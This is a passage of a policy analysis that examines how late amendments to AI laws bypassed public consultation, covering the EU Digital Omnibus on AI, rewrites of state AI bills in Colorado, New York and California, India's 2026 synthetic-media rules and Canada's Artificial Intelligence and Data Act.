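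The machinery exemption looks more like the trade ministry's exemption for advertising. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reported that the machinery exemption met a key demand from Germany and had been one of the main obstacles in the talks. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's lead negotiator, denied that it was a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained about confusing rules for machines. She had wanted to move twelve product laws in the same way, but the Council accepted only one. Legislators justify the move in the final law's preamble by citing the risk of overlapping rules and the "specific nature of machinery", without mentioning Germany.

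As a safeguard for the exemption, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. But legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The Commission had said in November that its amendments would not affect which systems the Act covered. Anyone who relied on that assurance and did not comment would have been wrong about the final law.

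### The ban on nudification systems

The Commission's proposal did not change the Act's list of banned practices. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in pictures, which caused an international scandal. On March 13, 2026, the Council added two bans to its version of the omnibus, one on "nudification" systems, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual ones, and one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Two parliamentary committees backed a ban on nudification five days later. Trilogues began on March 26, and negotiators reached a deal on May 7 after a nine-hour session.

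The ban covers far more than apps that advertise undressing. It applies to any system on the EU market if sexual images of identifiable people are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That potentially includes every general image generator. Legislators added pages of explanation in which they exclude cartoons and medical uses, make an exception for consent, and list filters and training a model to refuse as possible safeguards. They also acknowledge that a company has less control over a model once anyone can download it.

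The drafters had evidently heard from people who knew the technology. But the call for evidence closed five months before the Council's text appeared, so it could not have covered the ban. The formal advisory bodies had little more opportunity to comment on it. The data protection authorities delivered their opinion seven weeks before the Council acted. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, adopted its opinion on the day the parliamentary committees voted, and the Committee of the Regions adopted its own on the day of the final deal.

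This is partly excusable, because nobody could have commented in October on a scandal that happened in winter. But the scandal changed the politics more than the facts, since apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years. The Commission could have asked about them in September.

A second round of consultation might have improved the wording. Small developers could have explained which safeguards they can afford, and victims' groups could have described how users get around filters. A company might have asked whether one success in a thousand attempts counts as "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible".

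The Commission had time to consult the public on the Council's text. A thirty-day comment period starting when the text appeared would have closed on April 12, more than three weeks before the deal. It would not have needed to delay the ban on nudification, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes took effect only on December 2. The best argument for skipping comment is that almost nobody defends nudification, so a consultation risked giving companies another opportunity to weaken the ban. But companies could already contact negotiators privately, and a public consultation would at least have shown what they asked for.

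### Why the hurry?

The Commission's strongest argument for postponing the high-risk duties was timing. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and many governments had not named the authorities that would enforce the duties. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials two days after the proposal, argued that these delays were causing legal uncertainty and making it harder to prepare. If legislators had not passed the postponement by August 2, companies would have had to comply without the standards, and might then have stopped complying once it passed.

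Lawmakers nearly missed the deadline. Parliament approved the deal on June 16, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on June 29. The law entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An ordinary consultation on the full proposal in early 2026 could easily have made it late.

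This explains the speed of the delay but not of the other changes, since the August deadline didn't require a decision on machinery or on the registration of low-risk systems. The Commission had separated such questions before, when it revised the EU's corporate sustainability rules in early 2025. It put the postponement in a separate short bill, which Parliament and the Council adopted in about seven weeks while still debating the rest. The same approach would have protected companies from the August deadline and left time to consult on the other amendments. It would also have left companies unsure for longer about what rules they would face, which is a drawback, though probably a smaller one.

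The institutions were also partly responsible for the urgency. They had chosen the August date, and the Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025, so it knew of the problem long before it published a proposal.

The Commission justified the missing impact assessment by arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options worth comparing. It did not cite urgency. But BEUC, the European consumer organization, thought the amendments went far beyond targeted changes, and Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policies.

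The critics have the stronger argument. Starting the high-risk duties on a fixed date is a different policy from starting them when standards are ready, and Parliament and the Council both picked the one that the Commission had not. The Commission published a staff document with estimates of savings, but the Jacques Delors Centre calls it one-sided because it left out negative effects, such as the risk to individuals from delaying rules meant to protect them. The Centre also thinks that thin evidence makes the digital omnibuses vulnerable in court. The 2024 truck ruling supports that concern in principle, but a postponement with a documented reason is easier to defend than a new burden on an industry.

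European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, objected to the consultation itself. A month before the proposal, EDRi complained in its *Consultation response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* (2025) of extraordinarily short timelines and of "reality checks" that focused almost exclusively on industry. In these meetings, the Commission asks people about their practical experience with a law. It makes sense to invite companies, since they have to comply, but they will naturally talk about the cost of a duty, and the people it protects often do not know that an AI system has made a decision about them. The meetings therefore provide good evidence of a law's burdens but little evidence of its benefits. EDRi opposed reopening the AI Act at all, so a longer consultation would probably not have satisfied it.

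The omnibus also disappointed people who wanted more deregulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only delayed them. If she is right, the legislators rushed to pass a postponement and will have to reopen the harder questions before December 2027.

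### The Ombudsman's cases on urgent proposals

Six days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticized how the Commission prepares bills it considers urgent. Her inquiries covered three sets of proposals, on companies' duties to check their supply chains, on migrant smuggling and on farm policy. One inquiry is known as "the Omnibus case", but it concerns the earlier sustainability package. She therefore did not assess the AI bill, though the Commission prepared it under the same internal rules.

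Those rules, called Better Regulation, normally require an impact assessment and a public consultation before a major proposal, but allow exceptions for urgency. In the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), the Commission justified using these exceptions by citing farmers' protests across Europe, growing smuggling, and the demanding reporting duties that companies would soon face at a time of economic weakness. It added that Better Regulation is a set of tools and not binding law. The complainants, all civil society groups, replied that the public could legitimately expect the Commission to follow its own rules consistently.

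The Ombudsman largely agreed with them. She found that the rules do not define urgency, so the Commission's leaders could treat almost anything as urgent. She also found that the Commission kept poor records of who had granted the exceptions and consulted too narrow a range of people on the sustainability and farming bills. Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability bill. The paper meant to replace the farming bill's impact assessment came out seven months after the law had passed. She concluded that together these failings amounted to maladministration. She recommended that the Commission define urgency, record and explain each exception, and set up a procedure for consulting properly when it is in a hurry.

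The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, but the Commission accepted much of this. It promised to record exceptions and explain them when it publishes a proposal. In April 2026 it listed four considerations for deciding whether a proposal is urgent: an actual or expected shock or crisis, the consequences of not acting immediately, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

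The first three are reasonable, but the fourth could cover nearly any bill that the Commission's president wants quickly. The complainants wanted to limit urgency to defined situations such as natural disasters and public health emergencies, which seems too strict, since a legal deadline can also leave no time. The European Ombudsman closed the three cases on June 23 with her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which called the reference to political context too vague. She remained concerned that urgent lawmaking could become the norm, and said she would judge the new rules once the Commission had finished revising them and begun to apply them.

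The Ombudsman's most useful objection concerns the timing of comments. The Commission plans to make the call for evidence its main way of consulting on urgent bills. She was not convinced that this is enough, because a call for evidence comes at the start, when the Commission has disclosed little about what it intends to do. She wants people to be able to comment on its preferred options after it has worked them out. The AI omnibus had the same weakness, since its 513 respondents could say whether they wanted simpler rules but had no draft showing that the Commission meant to end registration.

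Under the April criteria, the postponement of the high-risk duties would qualify as urgent because of the legal deadline. The nudification ban probably would too, because harm continued without it. The machinery exemption would qualify only on political grounds. But the criteria apply only to Commission proposals, and both the ban and the exemption came from Parliament and the Council. The vague commitment in the 2016 agreement still applies to those amendments.

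## How have US states rewritten AI bills late in the process?

Colorado, New York and California have each rewritten a major AI bill when it was too late for most people to comment. The logical outgrowth test does not bind legislatures, so the public's chance to respond depended on custom, the sponsor's patience and a few constitutional waiting periods.

### Colorado's first attempts

In May 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law on the use of AI in decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. It put duties on developers and "deployers", the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and urged the legislature to amend it, according to Argento and Gordon, lawyers at the firm Littler. A month later Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor wrote in an open letter that they would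 consider delaying the law (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024).

The first attempt to revise it took place in public. A task force of 26 people, including four legislators, met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and posted its handouts and draft recommendations online. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by how much support they had. Members agreed on only a few fairly minor changes. They firmly disagreed about the duty to prevent discrimination, consumers' right to appeal, and whether companies should get a chance to correct violations before the state acts.

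Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend Colorado's AI law on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) describes the bill's hearing a week later. Rodriguez handed out an amendment that replaced the whole text, and the first witness spoke about six minutes after he began. None of the nine witnesses supported the bill. Within an hour, the committee killed it at Rodriguez's request.

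A special session in August went little better. Legislators thought they had a deal on a Sunday night, but it had collapsed by Monday morning, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. They cut the bill down until it only delayed the 2024 law from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) shows that the final version still had the title "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems".

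### The working group's draft

In October 2025 Polis convened a second group. Its 18 members came from AI developers, organizations that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups, according to The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025). The format resembled one that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed. This time the group met in private and had no legislators. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, said in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law* that this was "by design because of open meeting laws", which would have applied if legislators had taken part.

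The group published its draft on March 17, 2026, and Polis announced a unanimous agreement. But Coltrain and Klamann reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member had voted yes while asking for "targeted revisions". Discussions had continued into the night before, and one late issue was whether to exempt hospitals and insurers.

On May 1, Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189, which closely followed the draft. The new law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which in Colorado means software that processes personal data to produce output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone.

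| Subject | Law of 2024 | Working group's draft, March 2026 | Law of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable steps | No such duty | No such duty |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Detailed information about the system and the data | A clear notice that ADMT is in use | A clear notice that ADMT is in use |
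| After an unfavorable decision | Explanation, correction of data and a broad right of appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction, and human review where "commercially reasonable" | Same as the draft |
| Time to correct a violation before penalties | No general right | 90 days | 60 days, and only until 2030 |

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, adds that developers and deployers no longer have to report to the attorney general. Discrimination is still illegal under older state laws, and the new act requires courts to divide the fault between developer and deployer. The hospitals and insurers mostly got their exemptions. The law applies to hospitals mainly when they hire staff, and insurers covered by a separate state law on algorithms count as complying.

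Woodruff (2026), in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, called the bill virtually identical to the March draft except for the time allowed to correct violations. Rodriguez shortened that period because he considered it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill may also have changed the draft's treatment of contracts. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) voids contract clauses that protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own discrimination, but The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), on a news site run by the Chamber of Commerce, described the draft as leaving contract terms enforceable. The article may have left out an exception.

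### Under two weeks in the legislature

The Senate committee heard Colorado's SB26-189 on May 5, two working days after its introduction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses in an 86-minute session. Twelve supported the bill, ten wanted amendments, the working group's facilitator was neutral, and nobody opposed it.

Some of the requested amendments conflicted. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) reports that unions wanted to remove the period for correcting violations, while a group representing startups wanted to keep it past 2030. A policy researcher asked for annual audits. Jed Brown, a computer scientist, wanted people to be able to sue because he expected more violations than the attorney general's office could handle. The final act funds 0.4 of an additional position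 in that office for the first year.

The committee adopted two amendments, both of which the sponsors had handed out before testimony began. One set start dates for parts of the act, and the other replaced "other law" with "existing law", so none of the ten witnesses who asked for changes got one from the committee that day.

The House moved even faster. It received the bill on May 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Two committees and the full House approved it the next day, and the House held its final vote on May 9. The only House amendment concerned start dates. The Senate accepted the amendment on May 12, the day before the session ended, and Polis signed the bill on May 14.

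Supporters object to judging this process by its last two weeks. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reported that those who testified for the bill emphasized six months of work, hundreds of hours of negotiation and an unusual range of participants. The draft had been public for 45 days before the bill appeared, as long as the comment period California requires for a new agency rule. Labor and civic groups used that time to form a coalition, the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, which said it was "cautiously optimistic" about the bill.

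But nobody had to collect or answer comments during those 45 days. By the time the public could speak at a hearing, members of the working group had a strong reason to keep the text as it was. Adam Fox, a consumer advocate in the group, told the committee that any modification could disrupt the compromise and would need thorough vetting, which was probably true. Representative Javier Mabrey, who voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, told The Colorado Sun it was alarming that six months of work had produced a bill that did "nowhere near enough" to protect people.

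The private talks also left the reasons for the biggest change unclear. Rodriguez blamed the loss of the 2024 duties on technology companies' money, and told the committee that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction" on AI. Yet The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026) reports that he denied structuring the bill to meet federal concerns. A job applicant who has lost the protection of an impact assessment can't tell from these statements who asked for the change, or what the consumer groups received in return.

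The schedule was partly the legislators' choice. The 2024 law was due to take effect on June 30, so they had to act before the session ended on May 13. But they had a complete draft in mid-March, and introducing it at the start of April would have allowed a month of hearings. The deadline was also less pressing than it appeared, because the attorney general had agreed in April to suspend enforcement of the 2024 law after Elon Musk's company xAI and the U.S. Department of Justice challenged it in court.

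### New York's second bill

New York governors regularly sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, to change it. Governor Polis signed Colorado's 2024 law hoping that it would also be amended, but there was no agreed text for the changes, and the argument over them lasted two years.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the most advanced models. They would have to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

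Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after she and the sponsors had agreed on different terms. They dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The main duties now depend on whether a company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Much of the new wording came from a law California adopted in September. Some changes made the act stronger, such as a new oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The act also kept the 72-hour deadline, whereas California allows 15 days for most incidents.

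Outsiders could write to the governor or hire a lobbyist during the six months between the vote and the signature, and technology companies lobbied hard. But the state did not publish a draft of the new terms or invite comments on them. Press reports in early December described a proposal from the governor's office to replace nearly the whole bill with California's text, so people who followed the news had about two weeks' warning. A researcher who thought the release ban was the most important part of the bill had little opportunity to defend it, and no obvious reason to try while it was still in the text both chambers had passed.

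The legislature enacted the agreed text in 2026. Members could have rejected it and kept the June version, which Governor Hochul had already signed. They seldom do this, because a governor who could not rely on such agreements would veto more bills. The risk of a veto is also the best defense of the practice, since Hochul could have vetoed the RAISE Act outright and a weaker law may well be better than none. But that defense doesn't explain why the negotiators could not have published their draft a month before the signing.

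### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July the AI company Anthropic sent Wiener a list of amendments it wanted in exchange for its support. On August 15 a committee of the Assembly, the lower house, adopted several of them.

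Under the committee's changes, the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor precautions before harm had occurred or become imminent. The committee also removed a planned state agency for advanced models, along with criminal penalties for lying to it. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, a lower standard than the "reasonable assurance" of safety in the earlier text. The committee announced its decision at a hearing where it rules on many expensive bills in quick succession and takes no public testimony. The Assembly passed the bill 13 days later.

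This was more open than New York's process in one respect. Anthropic's letter was public, and Wiener acknowledged accepting some of its requests, so anyone could compare the two texts and see what the company had obtained. The changes did not go far enough for OpenAI and Meta, which still objected to the bill, while Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. The bill had taken this approach since February. The legislature spent its last weeks negotiating with companies about enforcement, so the August amendments could not have satisfied him.

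Wiener prepared his next bill, Senate Bill 53, differently. He began in early 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing resources. He added duties for AI developers only in July, after a group of experts convened by Newsom had taken public comment on a draft report and published the final version. These duties required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The legislature had two months to discuss them before the final vote in September, and Newsom signed the bill that month.

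Even so, about a week before that vote, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Early preparation reduced late bargaining but did not end it. It also meant that people had already debated the bill's main elements by the time legislators made these changes.

### Do waiting periods help?

California voters tried to slow such changes in 2016 by approving Proposition 54, which amended the state constitution to require the legislature to print a bill in its final form and post it online for at least 72 hours before the vote that passes it. The governor can waive the wait for an emergency. New York's constitution requires bills to be on members' desks in final form for three calendar legislative days. The governor can waive this requirement with a "message of necessity" certifying facts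 that call for an immediate vote. In *Maybee v. State of New York* (2005), the state's highest court declined to judge whether the facts a governor gives are sufficient, so the governor and legislative leaders can use the exception whenever they agree to.

The rules had little effect on the three late rewrites. The last amendments to both California bills came several days before the final votes, well within the limit. In New York, the important changes came after the legislature had voted, and by the time the chapter amendment went through its own waiting period, the governor and sponsors had already settled its content.

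Colorado's constitution requires each chamber to consider a bill on two separate days before passing it, and the House took little more than this minimum. The Senate amended the bill on May 6 and voted the next day, and the House amended it on May 8 and voted on May 9. Requiring a 72-hour wait between amendment and vote might have caused trouble. The wait would have pushed the final vote to May 13 at the earliest, the last day of the session, largely so that people could study corrections to the start dates. Such a rule also gives sponsors a reason to leave small mistakes in a bill.

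There seems to be little research on whether waiting periods improve laws. California would be a natural place to study this, since its legislature worked without a waiting period before 2016 and with one afterwards. But a fall in last-minute amendments would not be enough to show that laws had improved, because legislators may have moved their private bargaining a few days earlier.

A three-day wait also gives the most help to people who can respond that quickly. Opponents of Proposition 54 warned that it would let special interests attack delicate compromises, and Colorado's experience in August 2025 suggests how this could happen. Lobbyists sank that month's deal within half a day, according to the Miami Herald, and a small employer who does not follow the legislature would probably not have heard of it by then. Still, that employer would be worse off without a wait, because a text that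 passes overnight gives outsiders no time to respond, while lobbyists may have seen it beforehand.

### Can negotiation replace open comment?

Colorado's experience offers some support for negotiating in private. Its open task force could not agree on the duty to prevent discrimination or the right to correct violations, but a later closed group settled both within six months. People bargain more freely when they can make concessions without their own members finding out right away. But privacy may have helped less than it seems, because the second group was also under pressure from a start date that legislators had already postponed once, and it could work from the first group's published list of disagreements.

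Negotiating a draft can produce much of the information that a consultation would. Hospitals, unions and software companies know different things about hiring software, and they can question each other directly, unlike people who send in separate letters. Negotiation warns people less reliably, because it reaches only those who are invited or who happen to notice the published draft. It does least for accountability, because negotiators have to satisfy one another and seldom explain their compromises to anyone else.

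These weaknesses would have been fairly easy to fix in Colorado. The working group could have asked for written comments when it published its draft in March, and listed the main objections with its answers before the bill appeared. Its members could still have refused every request. These steps would have taken none of the legislature's time, though they might have made the group less united, since nearly all its members wanted revisions of their own. The public does get to comment formally later, when the attorney general must take written comments and hold a hearing on the rules that implement the act. Those rules can clarify what a company has to tell a rejected job applicant, but they can't restore the duty to check the software for discrimination before using it.

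## What did India and Canada change after inviting comment?

India's government can change its rules for online platforms without a vote in Parliament, so it can make late changes more easily than a US state legislature can. In February 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued final rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media. After the consultation, the ministry narrowed the definition of synthetic media and made the labelling requirement more flexible. It also added a three-hour deadline, which it had not proposed, for removing anything that the government or a court declares unlawful. Canada's government largely rewrote its AI bill partway through the hearings in Parliament, but the bill never passed.

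### India's draft and final rules

MeitY released its draft on October 22, 2025 and asked for comments by November 6, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns* (2025). It later extended the deadline by a week. The draft, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), defined synthetic content as any information created or altered with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". That could have included a chatbot's essay or a retouched holiday photo. A label had to fill a tenth of an image or run for the first tenth of a recording, which on a strict reading meant an hour of disclosure at the start of a ten-hour audiobook in a synthetic voice.

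The ministry issued the final rules on February 10, 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The table draws mainly on the comparison in Khaitan & Co's *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026).

| | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Users of large platforms declare synthetic uploads, and the platform checks and labels them | Same duty |
| Narrowed | Any computer-made or altered information that seems authentic | Only audio and visual material that realistically shows a person or event, with routine editing exempt |
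| Dropped | Label of a fixed size or length | Prominent label, no fixed size |
| Added | No change to the 36 hours for obeying a government or court order | 3 hours |
| Added | No change to the 24 hours for complaints about nudity and similar images | 2 hours |
| Added | Large platforms still only "endeavour" to use automated tools to find copies of removed content | They must use such tools |
| Added | Nothing on revealing users' identities | In some cases, platforms must identify an offending user to the complainant |

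Khaitan & Co attribute the narrower definition and the flexible label to feedback, so the case for a second round on them is weak.

The new deadline differs because it reaches beyond synthetic media. Kahaan Mehta of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy pointed out in ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026) that nothing in the text limits it to deepfakes. A small discussion forum with no AI features could have ignored the October draft, then learned in February that it had three hours instead of 36 to act on a government notice. The forum would have been in the same position as the audiobook platform, except that it had ten days to prepare. A US court would probably have found the October draft inadequate as notice of this change, and a test like the EU directive's, which is based on stricter requirements, would also have covered it.

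The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, objected to other additions in a statement reprinted in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026). Platforms must now try to block synthetic content that amounts to a "false document" or falsely portrays a person or event in a way likely to deceive. The foundation feared that this would catch satire and parody. Platforms have to rely on software to tell jokes from fraud, so the fear seems reasonable except for obvious jokes, which deceive nobody. The foundation also warned that giving a user's identity to a self-described victim without a court order could expose people to harassment.

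### Why three hours?

The government's main reason arose after the comment period. In early January 2026, it sent X a formal notice about the sexualized Grok images that also prompted the EU's nudification ban. Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, told ThePrint that if a platform takes such an image down after 36 hours, "the damage is done".

He is right about those images, but the two-hour limit on complaints about nudity already covers most of them. The three-hour limit also applies to disputed news reports and political cartoons, and the Grok scandal is a much weaker argument for applying it to them. About five weeks passed between the notice to X and the final rules, which was enough time for another 15 days of comment. In the meantime, X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts while the old deadlines were still in force.

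Singh also argued that platforms can easily meet the three-hour deadline, because they already remove copyrighted cricket clips within minutes. An industry expert agreed, telling ThePrint that a platform only has to click the link in the government's email and take the content down. T.V. Ramachandran of the Broadband India Forum, whose patron members include Meta and Google, replied that removal involves several internal checks and approvals and may not be feasible in two or three hours. They disagree about whether platforms should check that a notice is lawful before obeying it, since three hours is plenty without that check but very little with it.

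A second round of comment could have aired that question, which matters because of the volume of notices. Many of them go through Sahyog, a government portal that lets many agencies and state governments send takedown notices with few safeguards, according to Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026). Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, cites government figures showing that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 links between March and July 2026, nearly 2,000 a day. The Internet Freedom Foundation complained that the deadlines leave no time for meaningful human review, and that the person whose post is removed often never sees the notice.

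MeitY's FAQ on the rules, *IT Act & Rules* (2026), gives general reasons for the amendments, such as fraud and fake intimate images, and lists the old and new deadlines. It does not explain why the ministry chose three hours rather than, say, twelve.

Companies then asked the ministry to reconsider. ThePrint's *Govt refuses to dilute AI content rules* (2026) describes a closed meeting with Google, Meta and others that lasted about half an hour. The ministry's top civil servant said it would not reopen the rules and left after 20 minutes. Officials also refused to give companies more time, arguing that the draft had been public since October and that the final rules had not materially changed. That is a fair answer to a company that had done nothing about labels, but it is wrong about the deadlines, which were not in the October draft. Participants also heard that the Prime Minister's Office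 had taken an interest and that there was little room for flexibility. The public learned this only because people at the meeting talked to a reporter.

### What Indian law requires

India has a consultation policy, but it is hard to enforce because it is an internal government instruction rather than a statute. In 2014 the government told ministries to publish draft bills and rules for at least 30 days, with a justification and an estimate of their effects on rights and livelihoods, and then to post a summary of the comments. A ministry that finds this impractical can instead record its reasons in its note to the cabinet. The policy doesn't say when a ministry must hold a second round. MeitY's first round on synthetic media lasted less than 30 days, even with the extra week.

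Under India's General Clauses Act of 1897, when a law allows rules only after "previous publication", the ministry must publish a draft and consider objections to it. The Information Technology Act, under which MeitY made these rules, has no such condition and only requires the government to put finished rules before Parliament, which can change or annul them. Courts have seldom required consultation when the statute does not. In *Union of India v. Cynamide India* (1987), a case about drug prices, the Supreme Court held that the ordinary right to a hearing does not apply to lawmaking, including rules made by the executive.

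The Court was more sympathetic to consultation in *Cellular Operators Association of India v. TRAI* (2016). The telecoms regulator had ordered mobile operators to pay customers one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day. The judges struck the rule down as arbitrary and found that the regulator had also failed its statutory duty to act transparently. They also urged Parliament to pass a law modeled on the US Administrative Procedure Act, requiring regulators to consult the public and answer comments.

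A challenger to the three-hour deadline could quote these remarks, but they would probably not be enough to win. The judges said that rulemaking in general was outside the scope of their decision, and Parliament has not passed the law they asked for. MeitY has no transparency duty like the telecoms regulator's. Even if Parliament faithfully copied the American act, judges would still have to work out when a changed draft needs another round of comment, as they had to in the United States.

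### What happened after February

The duty to use automated tools has the most visible effects of the late additions. When a platform removes a post because of an official notice, it must now also use software to look for identical copies. A mistake in one notice can therefore affect thousands of posts.

Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. It attributes the rise to automatic detection of identical copies, not to more government orders. If so, many of the restrictions may have been what the rule intended. But the legal news site LiveLaw went to court after Instagram restricted two of its reels about Supreme Court proceedings, and the Delhi High Court agreed on November 19 to hear from the other side (LiveLaw, 2026). Six days later Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth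 wing, filed a second petition. According to Sinha, Meta had blocked the group's birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes, all of which carried opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's name or photograph.

Meta opposed Jain's petition on December 3, and the court adjourned the case until January 18. The court has not yet established whether the software made an error, whether someone had ordered the removal of a similar post, or both. Jain's and LiveLaw's petitions both seek to overturn the rule on automated tools, and a court could rule that it violates free speech without deciding whether the ministry should have consulted again.

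A second round of comment would have given the ministry better information but might not have prevented this. Engineers could have told the ministry how often matching software confuses two posts that share a photograph, and LiveLaw could have asked for an exception for court reporting. But the Internet Freedom Foundation had already objected in November 2025 to making platforms monitor their users, and the ministry went further in that direction anyway.

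Nearly ten months after the rules were issued, the ministry made one concession on secrecy, which addresses one of the foundation's complaints. On December 2, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported an official advisory asking platforms to share takedown notices with the users affected. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under a separate section of the law.

MeitY proposed further amendments on March 30, 2026, and again allowed 15 days for comment, according to NewsClick's *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026). It later extended the deadline, according to SFLC.in (2026), another digital rights group. One clause would oblige platforms to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that an official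 said in August the ministry might adopt this clause separately. This could matter more than any single deadline, because the ministry could then impose new duties through advisories without publishing a draft. The 2014 policy covers bills and rules, not advisories.

### Canada's act without a definition

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote federal privacy law. The government had not held a public consultation on the AI part, and took feedback only once the bill was before Parliament. The act placed duties on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so a company selling hiring software could not tell from the act whether it was covered. In March 2023 the government published a companion paper that included hiring tools among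 the likely candidates, but the paper had no legal force.

The House of Commons industry committee began its hearings on the bill on September 26, 2023. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister in charge of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, told it that the government was considering major amendments. Two days later the committee demanded the drafts. He sent an overview on October 3 but did not send the full text of the AI amendments until November 28, nine weeks after announcing them and 17 months after the bill was introduced.

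The new text answered the most common complaint by listing seven classes of high-impact system:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service and at what price
- the use of biometric data to identify people or judge their behavior
- the moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

The government could change the list by regulation, but only after weighing factors such as the severity of possible harm.

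Other changes did more than clarify the bill. The 2022 bill had no separate rules for general-purpose systems. Under the amendments, makers of these systems would have to assess foreseeable harms, test their safeguards and get a third party to check their compliance before release. They would also have to make "best efforts" to ensure that people could recognize the output as AI-generated. Any AI system that someone might mistake for a human would have to identify itself as AI. The original bill gave most investigative powers to the minister, whose department also promotes the industry. The amendments moved these powers to an AI and Data Commissioner, though the commissioner would still be part of the department.

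The amendments also helped companies. Their duties would begin only when they put a system on the market or into use, so they would not have to show compliance during research and development. As developers had asked, the amendments divided responsibilities between those who build a system and those who run it.

Champagne called the amendments "substantial and interlinked" and attached a guide that explained each group of changes and the feedback behind it. The guide is close to a change log and is much more than MeitY published. Its main weakness is that it attributes nearly every request to "stakeholders", so readers can't tell whether a bank, a union or an AI company wanted a given change.

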